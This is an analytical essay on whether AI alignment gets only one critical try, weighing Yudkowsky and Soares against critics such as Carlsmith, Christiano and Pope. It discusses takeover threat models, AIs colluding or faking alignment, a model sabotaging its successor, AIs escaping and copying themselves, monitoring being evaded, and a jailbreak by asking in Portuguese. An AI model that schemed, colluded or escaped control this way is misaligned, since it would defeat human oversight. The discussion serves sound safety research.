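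Jupiter's moons, discovered in 1610, showed that some bodies circle something other than the Earth, but they did not settle the matter either. Galileo soon saw that Venus goes through a full set of phases, as the Moon does, which is impossible in Ptolemy's system. But both observations fitted a compromise that Tycho Brahe had published in 1588, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth. Many astronomers adopted it. Most came to accept a moving Earth only later in the century, as Kepler's tables proved better at predicting the planets' positions and Newton explained their orbits by gravity in 1687.

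This longer history partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. When the evidence turned against the old theory, many astronomers moved to another wrong one, so a few retries might not be enough. But Copernicus and Kepler both favoured a Sun-centred system before anyone had pointed a telescope at the sky, and Kepler worked out the shape of Mars's orbit from Brahe's naked-eye measurements. They found most of the right answer before the evidence that persuaded their colleagues was available, but that would help little if the developers of the first superintelligence needed such evidence too.

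Jupiter's moons are also an odd example of learning from failure, because nothing had gone wrong. Galileo drew conclusions about the solar system from a smaller system that resembled it. Alignment researchers hope to learn about powerful AIs from weaker ones in much the same way, though Yudkowsky thinks they cannot learn enough. The example shows that people need evidence to correct a theory, but not that the evidence has to come from the dangerous system itself.

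### From "solvable" to "unsolved"

Anyone can open a three-digit lock by trying all 1,000 combinations. With only one attempt, a stranger has one chance in a thousand, but the owner, who knows the combination, will open it. Similarly, even if people would be certain to solve alignment given retries and time, they might also solve it without them. MIRI concedes that retries and time would be enough for success, but to forecast doom it also needs a reason to think that people will fail without them.

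Yudkowsky does not skip this step, since most of *AGI Ruin* consists of separate reasons for expecting disaster. The argument needs four further premises:

1. At some level of ability, an AI's failure would be final, because people could neither survive it nor undo it.
2. Someone will run an AI at that level before people know how to make it safe.
3. What people learn from weaker AIs will not be enough to make that AI safe.
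4. An attempt by people who have not learned enough is very unlikely to succeed.

Yudkowsky argues that competition will lead someone to make the attempt. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups will become able to build a dangerous AI. He writes that if all the leading developers held back, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. He also argues that a careful company could not protect the world with a harmless AI, because no "pivotal weak act" exists, meaning a pivotal act that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out and that people cannot already manage without it. The claim that someone will make the attempt is the only premise that governments could choose to make false.

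He doubts that earlier lessons will suffice mainly because developers cannot train an AI by letting it kill people and then correcting it. They have to train it where it is harmless and rely on its good behaviour lasting once it is dangerous. He expects abilities to rise sharply at some point and break many safeguards at about the same time. Researchers can compare this expectation with what happens as present systems improve, but they interpret that evidence very differently.

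Yudkowsky bases his claim that a first attempt will likely fail on a pattern he also described on Bankless, in which newcomers to a hard problem grow pessimistic as their ideas fail. If the first failure kills everyone, nobody will reach that stage, so in *AGI Ruin* he urges researchers to be pessimistic in advance. This is a reasonable correction for overconfidence, but it does not show how often first attempts fail. People who expect to be overconfident can also prepare more thoroughly, and some first attempts at hard problems have succeeded.

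### Critical tries that people survive

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, begins by showing that situations with only one chance are common. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water would be unable to learn from the mistake if it contained a deadly poison, but people don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. Likewise, scientists who run a small new experiment near a supervolcano would have no second chance if it somehow caused an eruption that killed everyone, but this need not trouble them if the evidence shows that such an eruption is extremely unlikely.

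As these cases show, the premise that a failure would be final is separate from the premise that failure is likely. Having no second chance makes a given risk much worse, but it does not create the risk.

Carlsmith then changes the volcano example so that the evidence is ambiguous and the scientists put the chance of disaster at 10 percent. Every way of running the experiment may be safe without their knowing it, in which case their skill makes no difference. He thinks that some attempts at alignment might be similar. Developers might be unsure whether an AI is scheming, which means pretending to be aligned to gain power later. If the usual training methods do not produce schemers, the developers will survive without having discovered how to prevent scheming. Carlsmith still regards a gamble with such odds as extremely frightening. But the example shows why people could fail to learn enough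 and still succeed, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on this being very unlikely.

People also get some difficult things right on the first safety-critical try. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing, and he attributes such successes to practice in similar situations with lower stakes. The history of Apollo 11 supports him. Before it flew in July 1969, Apollo 8 had carried a crew around the Moon, Apollo 9 had tested the lander in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 had flown it to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface. The programme's worst failure, a fire that killed three astronauts in January 1967, happened during a rehearsal on the ground, and engineers redesigned the capsule before anyone flew in it. The Soviet Union tested its own Moon rocket, the N1, much less. Its engineers never fired the complete first stage on the ground, and all four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed.

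*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* opens with a less reassuring example, the Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade seriously. NASA had prepared for remote repairs by making it possible to change the lander's software from Earth. In November 1982, controllers sent it new instructions for charging the battery. These overwrote the data that kept its antenna pointed at Earth, and the mission ended because the controllers never regained contact.

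Physicists have both succeeded and failed at predicting how a new nuclear weapon would behave in its first test. Before the first atomic test in 1945, they calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. In 1954, after years of successful tests of other designs, physicists expected the American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients.

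The question for alignment is therefore how closely safe tests can resemble the dangerous case. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can observe an AI where it has no opportunity to take over, and must predict what it will do when it has one. He does not think such predictions are always hard. He is confident, for example, that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. An AI also needs to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every conceivable one.

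But he lists several things that make AI a worse case than the Moon. If an AI's work is too complicated for developers to follow, they may be unable to judge whether its behaviour is good, even in a safe test. They may also recognise bad behaviour but be unable to train it away. They cannot rehearse some situations, such as a world in which someone has actually invented a new technology. As an AI becomes more able, fewer tests remain safe, since a sufficiently persuasive AI might be dangerous even to talk to. Its internal workings are hard to understand, and it may be trying to mislead its testers, a problem engineers do not face with bridges or rockets.

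### When a failure would be final

Even a badly misaligned AI cannot kill everyone if people can stop it. Carlsmith's 2024 essay therefore ties the critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", a term Yudkowsky and Soares also use. An AI has this advantage if an attempt by it to kill or disempower all humans would succeed. Until then, people are safe because AIs lack that ability, and afterwards their safety depends on what AIs choose to do. Carlsmith describes four forms the advantage could take and judges how far people could avoid each while still using superhuman AI.

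| Kind of advantage | Who would be able to take over | What disaster would require | Prospects of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI without help from others | That this AI tries | Plausible, and worth working towards |
| Coordinated | A group of AIs acting together | That all of them try and coordinate | Harder, because people will probably rely on AIs to restrain other AIs |
| Short-term correlated | Several AIs that seek power separately within a short period | That all of them do so in that period | Harder still, because stopping them from coordinating is not enough |
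| Long-term correlated | Several AIs that seek power separately over a long period | That all of them do so over that period | Easier than in the short-term case, because people have time to respond |

Carlsmith treats many copies of an AI as one agent if they share goals for the world, and he includes any successors they train to have those goals. A unilateral takeover could therefore involve a vast number of running programs. To prevent one, he wants power to be widely distributed and defensive technology to be good, so that the rest of the world remains strong relative to any one AI. This might fail if one AI started far ahead, or could copy or improve itself very fast. He thinks it is not obvious whether any AI will ever gain a unilateral advantage.

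He also notes that the advantage would probably arrive gradually. Successive AIs might each have a somewhat better chance of succeeding, and their developers might not know which was the first to be dangerous. An AI with poor odds might then act too early. A commenter on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* suggests that an AI with only a 10 percent chance might try anyway because it expects stronger AIs to replace it. People would probably survive that attempt and could learn from it. The commenter adds that an AI with a 95 percent chance would still be in a situation that the earlier attempt had not tested.

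The coordinated form is harder to avoid because the best defence against one powerful AI may be another. A government might need an AI to defend its computers against a superintelligent hacker, and an AI-run army to face a hostile one. Companies might need AIs to supervise assistants whose work no human can follow. If those defenders all joined the AIs they were guarding against, people might have no way left to resist. Carlsmith thinks some group of AIs will probably reach this position if development continues unabated.

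Carlsmith does not consider it inevitable. Some of the defence could come from software without goals, from tools whose behaviour humans can verify, or from humans with enhanced abilities. Defenders might also have an advantage over attackers in some areas. And if people monitored AIs' communications well enough, AIs that could win together might be unable to coordinate. He thinks that research on preventing such coordination is neglected and could be an important protection against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but he doubts it would work against highly superintelligent ones.

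Yudkowsky thinks this kind of defence is hopeless once AIs are intelligent enough. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines an AI that secretly wants paperclips checking a design by another that secretly wants staples. The designer could commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that let the design through. If the checker could verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, both would gain by deceiving the humans, even though neither had told the other what it wanted. Yudkowsky says human-level intelligences could not make such a bargain. Carlsmith also expects the defence to fail at the highest levels of ability, but he and Yudkowsky disagree about how much use people could make of AIs below that level.

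In the correlated forms, the AIs do not need to cooperate. Carlsmith imagines one AI escaping from its developer and copying itself onto computers in one country, and another doing the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. Enough such escapes could leave humans powerless, even if the AIs were fighting one another. If the escapes came six months apart, though, people might contain each one before the next. Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that the AIs would all act at exactly the same moment by chance. But a war or a natural disaster could give many of them an opportunity at once, and one visible rebellion could prompt others to join in the hope of sharing the gains.

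How much safety this offers depends on whether AIs fail together. If a takeover needs the AIs of five developers, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of joining, all five join about 3 percent of the time. If the developers trained their AIs with the same methods and made the same mistake, the figure could be close to 50 percent. A world with many AIs is therefore much safer than a world with one dominant AI only if their faults differ. Carlsmith suggests examining how this works among people. No individual could take over the world alone, but some groups could perhaps take over their own countries, which raises the question of how much of their restraint comes from good motives.

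### Replies on the idea of a final failure

MIRI's argument does not require a single dominant AI. In a passage from the book's supplement, quoted by the same commenter, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between the time before and after "a superintelligence or set of superintelligences" could kill everyone. Preventing any one AI from gaining a unilateral advantage would therefore rule out one version of their premise, but not the version in which several AIs coordinate.

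Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that people in the field increasingly doubt that they must get alignment right the first time, though Yudkowsky has not changed his mind. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough, argues that no new model will have a decisive strategic advantage, because training one takes a lot of capital, models improve relatively slowly during training, and progress between models has been smooth. Rivals would therefore always have something nearly as good. These are good reasons to doubt a sudden takeover by a single AI, but weaker reasons to doubt a takeover by AIs acting together, since smooth progress would give many of them similar abilities.

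Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, agreed with Garriga-Alonso that a single new model could probably not take over directly. He worries that developers will use a misaligned model to design the next one. The misaligned model could make its successor loyal to it and leave any takeover to that more capable system. The fatal mistake would then be to trust a model that posed no direct danger, perhaps long before any AI had a decisive advantage. Developers could still find and repair the sabotage, so the mistake would be final only if they missed it for long enough.

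A commenter on Carlsmith's essay made a broader version of this point. People may lose control without any AI seizing it, for example if they start a process that then goes badly and that they are unable or unwilling to stop. An economy that depends on AIs with bad aims might be too costly to shut down by the time people notice the problem. The commenter argues that in these cases people could in principle learn enough from safer experience, but won't without a huge effort.

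Another commenter argued that someone in the past, told that everyone would carry an AI agent in their phone and rely on it for directions, might have feared a takeover, yet nobody worries that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, will conspire to misdirect its users. The commenter thinks that by the time AIs are able to coordinate a takeover, people may know enough about how they work not to fear one. This is a reason to distrust predictions from pure reasoning. The commenter disputes how much people will have learned by then, but not that a successful takeover would be final.

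Of the four premises, the claim that some failure would be final therefore holds up best against these replies, provided that it covers groups of AIs and slow losses of control. This broader version implies less about any particular attempt. If disaster requires several AIs to go wrong, or people to overlook a problem for years, people have more chances to prevent it than in Yudkowsky's scenario, where everyone dies in the same second.

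### How likely the first attempt is to fail

Much of the disagreement with MIRI concerns this last premise. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith finds it the weakest step in the book's argument. As he reconstructs that argument, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that present methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, that what such AIs most want would be worthless by human standards, and that a superintelligence would be able to get it. He thinks it plausible that AIs will have strange drives. But he says the argument requires very high confidence that, if they do, the first critical try will fail, and that the book does not justify that confidence.

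He objects that an AI with strange motives will behave strangely in some possible situations, but it may never meet those situations, and the strange behaviour may not be an attempt to seize power. He compares this with programs that recognise pictures of cats. They make some mistakes that no human would make, which suggests that they do not see cats as people do, but they are still reliable enough for many uses on pictures unlike those they trained on. An AI might similarly follow instructions for inhuman reasons and remain safe. It would need a strong aversion to actions such as resisting shutdown, but it would not need to want the same future as its makers.

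Carlsmith also thinks the book assumes too readily that a takeover would have almost no downside for the AI. If an AI could easily take over in many ways, even a slight desire for power could be enough to motivate it. If people have closed off many of the routes, the AI has to weigh the risk of failure and its own reluctance to use the remaining ones. He would therefore combine limits on what AIs can do with training that shapes what they want, and he thinks imperfect limits can help.

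The comparison with cats has a weakness, which Carlsmith partly concedes. Misclassifying a picture does not end the world, so AI has to be far more reliable than an image classifier. He also sets aside AIs that deliberately deceive their testers, the kind that worries Yudkowsky most. He remains alarmed about relying on strange, smarter-than-human AIs to refuse power, and he concludes only that the attempt might work, not that it would be safe.

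*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but disputes that people must make one enormous leap in AI capability. Each generation of AI could be only slightly more capable than the last, and the previous generation could help to check it, so nobody would ever have to align something vastly smarter than its supervisors. The essay considers the book's arguments compatible with a chance of takeover anywhere between 10 and 90 percent.

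Dividing the leap into smaller steps helps only if each step is safe enough. If people had a 50 percent chance of surviving one large leap, they would need a better than roughly 96.6 percent chance of surviving each of 20 small steps to improve their odds. This may well be achievable when each new AI closely resembles one that people already understand. But a fault that passes unnoticed from one generation to the next, as Hubinger fears, would make the steps less independent than they look.

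One commenter replied that the critic's first step, building an AI that people can trust, already assumes a solution to alignment. The commenter also disputed the idea that an uncertain question deserves a middling probability. The last digit of the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 139 must be 0, because 10 is one of the factors, but someone who hasn't noticed this might give each digit the same chance. The commenter believes that Yudkowsky's reasoning about AI is almost as conclusive once a person has seen it. However, the argument about the last digit convinces nearly everyone within a minute, while many specialists have read Yudkowsky's reasoning closely and remain unconvinced.

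Suppose that all four premises must hold for disaster to happen, and that each probability assumes the earlier premises are true. If someone gives each premise 90 percent, the chance of disaster is 0.9^4, or about 66 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 41 percent. To reach the 98 percent that the critic attributes to Yudkowsky, each premise would need about 99.5 percent.

Yudkowsky has long objected to calculations of this kind, which he says commit the multiple-stage fallacy. People divide an event into many steps, give each a modest-sounding probability, and so make almost anything look unlikely. He argues that they tend to forget how much more probable the later steps become if the earlier ones have happened, and that they ignore other routes to the same result. Both complaints have some force here. If weaker AIs teach people too little, for example, a failed first attempt becomes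 much more likely, and surviving it would not end the danger.

Carlsmith himself notes in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that each later leap to a more dangerous situation is also a critical try. Without the retries of Yudkowsky's imagined century, in which one success among many attempts is enough, people need every leap to succeed. A 95 percent chance of surviving each of ten leaps gives only about a 60 percent chance of surviving them all. But Carlsmith expects that later leaps could become easier, because a successful first leap would be good evidence that people's methods worked and would give them a powerful and trustworthy AI to help with the next.

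## Whether failures of weaker AI count as retries

AI developers fail often, and so far humanity has survived every failure. When a chatbot insults its users or invents a court case, the company changes the training and releases a better version a few months later. MIRI's critics ask why these failures should not count as retries, if retries would solve alignment. They do meet the definition of a retry, because humanity survives them and developers notice them and learn from them. The dispute is about whether those lessons transfer to an AI strong enough to kill everyone.

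### Learning before the critical try

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to *AGI Ruin* in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. His first listed disagreement is that Yudkowsky conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers already have small models of alignment failures to study, standards for understanding neural networks that they cannot yet meet, and open theoretical questions, and he expects ordinary trial and error to work on all of these. He worries that nothing forces anyone to finish this work before a company builds AGI. He therefore thinks the lack of a second chance makes the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder for scientists.

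The charge is only partly fair. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky grants that weaker systems teach people a good deal. But the concession that unlimited retries could solve alignment encourages the confusion, because it compares a century of retries with full-strength systems to a single attempt. Developers are in neither position, since they will make a great many harmless attempts before the dangerous one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives a more careful version in *On AGI Ruin*. He writes that having to succeed quickly and on the first try turns a very difficult but potentially solvable problem into one that is all but impossible. He finds this plausible but is not at all confident of it. In his version, the claim depends on how much people can learn in the time they have.

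Matthew Barnett, a researcher who later co-founded a company that works on automating jobs, objected to the phrase "first try". Barnes's *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a guide for donors, had said that people must align a powerful AI at the first attempt. Barnett commented on the guide in June 2024 and considered two readings of this claim. If it meant that the first general AI will kill everyone if it is misaligned, he thought it was already looking false, because existing systems were fairly general yet far too weak to disempower humanity. If it meant that people cannot undo the decision to deploy AI widely, he accepted that it could be true, but said the same of the internet and electricity, so it gives no special reason to treat AI differently.

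That leaves the last system people build before they lose power, which Barnett said would be better called a "last try". Many attempts at aligning general systems would come before it, each adding evidence about how hard the next would be. He also expected AI to do much of the research behind it, which made him wonder how far it would be humanity's try at all. In a footnote he argued that progress is gradual. Scores on broad tests, such as a large set of exam questions that researchers then used to compare models, had risen in small steps, and the sudden new abilities that some researchers reported were usually narrow or a product of how they were measured.

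People would still have to succeed at a last try, whatever it is called, but Barnett's point is about how well prepared they would be when they made it. The earlier retry model, again with invented numbers, shows how much their chances depend on what they learn from each failure. Suppose that an untrained civilisation has a 1 percent chance on the critical try, and that 200 harmless failures come first. If each failure adds a quarter of a percentage point to that chance, the critical try succeeds 51 percent of the time. If each adds a hundredth of a point, it succeeds 3 percent of the time. MIRI and its critics can therefore agree on the number of failures and still disagree about the chance of success, because they have very different views of how much each failure helps.

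Barnett has since become more dismissive. In an essay replying to critics of their company, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. They have a commercial interest in the answer, but the lack of evidence they describe is a problem for anyone who wants to estimate how much a harmless failure is worth.

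### Pope's ordinary engineering problems

The most detailed argument that lessons do carry over comes from Quinton Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a reply to the Bankless interview. Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5 percent, starts with the many ways people have tried to make AI more capable. They have trained networks to design other networks' training, let networks edit their own internal values, evolved new designs by simulated natural selection, and had language models write their own programming exercises. Most of these ideas did not work very well, and those that did were usually compatible with existing alignment methods.

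His main example of such a method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it towards the preferred ones. He expects this to work on networks designed by simulated evolution, just as it does on those designed by people. Some new methods would need adjusting. For example, developers who had taught a network to train other networks using one kind of data might have to teach it further before it could handle human feedback. Pope calls such difficulties "ordinary engineering challenges" and does not expect a new capability to make every earlier alignment method useless at once.

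Pope also rejects Yudkowsky's comparisons of AI to rockets and computer security. A rocket will explode if engineers double its fuel and change nothing else, whereas doubling the size of a neural network usually works and often improves it. In security, a defence that stops 99 percent of attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers study it. Pope thinks no such opponent exists when developers train an AI's values. If a method gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time, the training process will not learn to defeat it, and developers could get closer to 100 percent by having separately trained AIs check one another.

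If each system has a 99 percent chance of success and a single failure is fatal, the chance of getting through 100 systems in succession is only about 37 percent. Having AIs check one another helps only where their faults differ. Pope accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an intelligent opponent, but he argues that developers are not facing one while they work out how to avoid creating it. That is true as long as they have not already created one without realising it.

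Pope's more fundamental argument is against the comparison with natural selection, Yudkowsky's favourite evidence that good behaviour in training does not last. Humans evolved to like foods such as honey and gazelle, then invented ice cream and liked it better. Yudkowsky treats this as a trained system behaving unexpectedly in a new environment. Pope replies that evolution shaped the genome, which only sets up how a brain will learn, and that each person acquires tastes through experience. A modern child likes ice cream because the child ate some and enjoyed it. On this view, a prehistoric hunter and a modern child are like two networks of the same design with different training data. Their different tastes are unsurprising, and are weak evidence of how one finished network will behave when its surroundings change.

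This is a good objection to the analogy as Yudkowsky uses it, but it is weaker for an AI that keeps learning after release. Like the child, such an AI would pick up new tastes from whatever rewarded it. Pope himself says the field is making steady progress towards continuous learning. Several readers also pointed out that his advice not to reward an AI for bad actions covers only actions that come up during training. An AI might later meet a tempting option that nobody had thought to reward or punish.

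Yudkowsky had said that people learn who the real experts are by watching them break things, as in cryptography. Pope answers that alignment experiments rarely give as clear a signal as a broken code, a point that also helps his opponents. His example is a worry that gradient descent might produce "optimization demons", patterns inside a network that persist by exploiting flaws in the training process. One researcher built an artificial system with 16 dimensions in which this happened. About two and a half years later, another researcher tried a version with 1,000 dimensions, still far smaller than any real network, and the results weakly suggested that the problem shrinks as systems grow. People drew different conclusions from these results.

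Pope tells this story to show that alignment is unlike security, but it also shows how slowly researchers can learn from a failure when they cannot agree that it was one. The experiments were cheap and put nobody in danger, but the question was still open several years later. Having many harmless attempts helps much less under these conditions than it would in a field with clear results.

Other failures have been easier to interpret. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier discusses Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became jealous after it failed to break up a journalist's marriage. Yudkowsky and Soares use Sydney as an example of an AI turning out strangely, and Collier replies that developers dealt with the problem reasonably well. By September 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and openly hostile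 behaviour of that kind was extremely rare. People survived this failure, noticed it within days and largely corrected it. Collier agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that methods which worked on a small model from 2023 may not work on much more capable ones. She objects that they present current failures as a warning and leave out the repairs.

### MIRI's reasons to expect little transfer

Yudkowsky argues in items 10 to 13 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that developers can safely train AI only within a narrow range of capability, because an AI much smarter than people might manipulate them just by writing text for them to read.

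The AI would also have to do something that nobody could rehearse. Yudkowsky expects a decisive use of AI, or pivotal act, to involve work on the scale of building nanotechnology, and developers could not afford a million failed attempts at that during training. Nor would they get 1,000 tries at burning the world's GPUs, if only because other people would notice. The AI must therefore be good at applying what it learned in cheap, safe practice to a very different situation, and its good behaviour must carry over too. This step of the argument assumes that a pivotal act is needed. If people instead used many AIs for ordinary research and commerce, the gap between practice and use would be much smaller, and developers could narrow it further by expanding an AI's duties gradually.

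A gradual approach would still leave the faults that Yudkowsky expects to stay hidden until an AI is highly capable, when it has new options and probably new ways of thinking. In item 13 he allows that people who foresaw such a fault could try to cause it early, in a system too weak to do harm, and study it there. Christiano's small models of alignment failures are attempts to do this.

Yudkowsky names three conditions for studying failures of weaker AI to help. Researchers would have to predict all the problems that will appear later, though their list could include others. They would have to produce those problems early. Their solutions would also have to work on the real problems, not just the laboratory versions. He thinks that meeting all three conditions for every really dangerous problem "sounds possibly kinda hard".

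The conditions are demanding even if researchers usually meet them. Suppose that ten problems appear only at dangerous levels of ability, and that researchers have a 90 percent chance of meeting each condition for each problem. They would solve any given problem in advance 73 percent of the time, and all ten only about 4 percent of the time. But that calculation assumes that every unsolved problem is fatal. If only one unsolved problem in ten would kill everyone, people would survive about 76 percent of the time. A single good theory might also solve several problems at once. Yudkowsky restricts his conditions to the dangerous problems, but he does not say how many he expects or why a partial solution would so rarely be enough.

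The book's supplement describes the same gap in terms of what an AI believes it can do. In a passage quoted in a comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the AI people can safely test "is operating under a different regime" from the AI that matters, because only the latter correctly sees itself as having a realistic option of killing everyone. They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt, but say those engineers have robust tools and strong predictive theories, which nobody working on AI has.

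*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (Soares, 2023) explains why even a good theory might not be enough. The last of its three obstacles is that most theories fail at their first real trial. Soares imagines a country that wants to make a man called Bob its dictator. People first make him the pretend dictator of his town and watch whether he abuses the position. Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his good conduct is weak evidence of what he will do when he can order the army to threaten parliament.

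Developers might do better than the townspeople because they can look inside an AI. Soares says that with a developed theory of how it thinks, they could try to read its mind, or feed it false experiences so that it believed it had a chance to betray them. But they would be relying on the theory to judge whether the AI's state in the laboratory matched the one it would enter when the chance was real, and the theory would not be properly tested until then.

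Soares gives Newtonian mechanics as an example of a theory that fails outside its range. It predicted an enormous number of observations very well, but someone who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss. The only warnings were small, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. He adds that the theory is good enough to put a satellite into orbit, which is one reason he favours asking an AI to do as little as possible beyond what people have already tested.

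The history of Mercury's orbit is a more interesting case than he suggests. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he had predicted. In 1859 he reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, and he again proposed an unseen planet. Astronomers searched for this planet, named Vulcan, for decades. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity. Astronomers had therefore noticed the failure, without any danger, 56 years before anyone explained it, and in the meantime had tried a fix that had worked for Uranus. This supports MIRI's view that a known failure can persist after people try a fix that worked before. But the evidence against Newton's theory was available without anyone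 travelling near the speed of light, and people did eventually work out what it meant.

A commenter on Soares's essay cited the Wright brothers as a case where safe practice did transfer. Many of their rivals put an engine on an aircraft and crashed before they could steer it. The Wrights worked on gliders, found that much of the published data on wings was wrong, and collected their own. According to the commenter, they solved steering quite quickly once their gliders flew well enough for them to work on it. An alignment researcher could conclude that people learn to control a machine by making it more capable in stages. Control on a glider carried over to powered flight because air acts on a wing the same way with or without an engine. But the Wrights' first powered aeroplane, in December 1903, was hard to control, and they needed two more years of flights and crashes to make a practical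 one.

Soares also thinks failures help less than they seem to, because a researcher who finds out why an AI goes wrong will often see how to make it work better too. He expects the gains in ability to come sooner than the gains in safety, so each retry might teach people something about alignment while bringing the dangerous level of ability closer. Pope's example of human feedback suggests this is at least partly true, because the feedback made chatbots both better behaved and much more useful.

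### How sharp the break would be

In their reviews of the 2025 book, Collier and the writer Jakub Kraus both dispute the premise that makes the concession matter, that humanity gets only one try, though neither mentions the concession itself. Collier quotes the book's statement that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test" and replies that people will have more than one if AI improves continuously, even quickly. In her view, Yudkowsky and Soares need a sudden jump in ability to make their case, and they barely argue for one. Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of her review that his arguments do not depend on a sudden jump.

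Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, asks why MIRI expects "such a clean break" between AI weak enough to study and AI powerful enough to end human control. He suggests that MIRI may be assuming a threshold like the one human intelligence crossed after it diverged from that of chimpanzees. Without such a threshold, he thinks, aligning AI in small steps could remain useful. He also notes that a technology's history can make it look more or less dangerous. Nuclear weapons developed from explosives that were already lethal, while the predecessors of a superintelligence are so far mostly chat assistants that have done comparatively little harm.

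*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Collier's review of the book, gives an answer that does not rely on a jump. The answer, as Collier quotes it in the discussion of the reply, is that the book concerns a misaligned superintelligence able to take over the world. People might learn something useful from a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed, but they would still have no experience of an AI that could succeed. This is true by definition, however gradual progress is, so it does not establish very much. A pilot who has landed in every wind up to 40 knots has no experience of 41, but the earlier landings are still useful preparation.

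Collier responds that intelligence alone does not make an AI able to take over. Biological manufacturing matters in the book's story of a takeover, and she says the biologists she has spoken to expect it to require slow experiments that no amount of thought could replace. She also argues that what an AI can do depends on how people respond, with or without the help of other AIs. She therefore expects a wide range of ability levels at which AIs surpass human experts but could not defeat humanity on their own. If she is right, people will be able to observe systems much closer to the dangerous kind than any that exist now.

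However, an AI in that range might behave well because it knows it could not yet win. People would learn a great deal about its abilities and ordinary mistakes, but much less about what it would do with a real opportunity. Soares's story about Bob applies as much to a very capable candidate for dictator as to a stupid one.

Much of the discussion concerns Sable, the AI in the book's fictional takeover. Its developers contained earlier models with what the book calls clever tricks, which fail after Sable begins to think in a way that the monitoring tools do not track. Collier asks why, if Sable is only a stronger version of earlier models, nothing people learned from those models helps to contain it. A commenter answers that safeguards have broken in this way before. The book gives the example of chatbots that companies trained in English, in late 2022, to refuse requests for drug recipes.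 In 2024 users could still get past the refusal by asking in Portuguese. Collier calls the general argument from past mistakes fair, but says that supervision has also worked in many cases, and that a record of errors is a reason for care and does not prove that people must fail.

The Portuguese example is a small case of developers noticing a failure without learning its full lesson. Companies knew that their models would give out dangerous information, and they corrected the problem in the form they had seen. The correction did not cover the same request in another language, even though the models understood both languages well. This gap showed up without any increase in the models' intelligence. Once users had found it, developers could work on it too, which is how retries are supposed to work.

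### A model in which passing the test is not enough

A hidden fault can become disastrous without an abrupt jump in ability. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, August 2026) shows how this could happen, using a mathematical model in which researchers train an agent until its values pass a check and then release it to improve the world. The world has a finite number of possible states. People give each state *x* a value *f*(*x*) between 0 and 1, and the agent gives it a value *g*(*x*). The agent passes if *f* and *g* differ on at most a share *β* of the states.

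After release, the agent shifts the world towards the states it values most. The model represents the agent's strength by a number *k*. When *k* is zero, the agent changes nothing, and as *k* grows, probability concentrates on the states with the highest *g*. The researchers call *g* catastrophic if the expected value to people approaches the lowest value of any state as *k* grows without limit, whatever the starting probabilities and whichever optimisation method the agent uses.

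They prove that if people see no state as perfect, and do not value all states equally, a catastrophic agent can pass whenever *β* is at least 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of states. The agent needs to misjudge only one state. It can agree with people about every other state but give the worst one a value of 1, so that it prefers that state to any other. Perfect states offer some protection, because the agent would have to misjudge every one of them too. If people rate *m* states as perfect, and use at least three different values overall, a catastrophic agent can pass only if *β* is at least (*m* + 1)/*N*.

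The paper's example is an agent that controls two railway switches, each of which can send a train straight on or into a turn. People value the four possible results at 0.9 when both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 when only one turns, depending on which, and 0 when both turn and collide. The agent gives the first three the same values but rates the collision at 1. One of the paper's optimising methods multiplies the starting probability of each state *x* by *e* to the power *kg*(*x*), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the four results are equally likely at the start, this method gives the following outcomes.

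| Strength of the agent (*k*) | Chance of a collision | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 percent | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31 percent | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70 percent | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99 percent | 0.01 |

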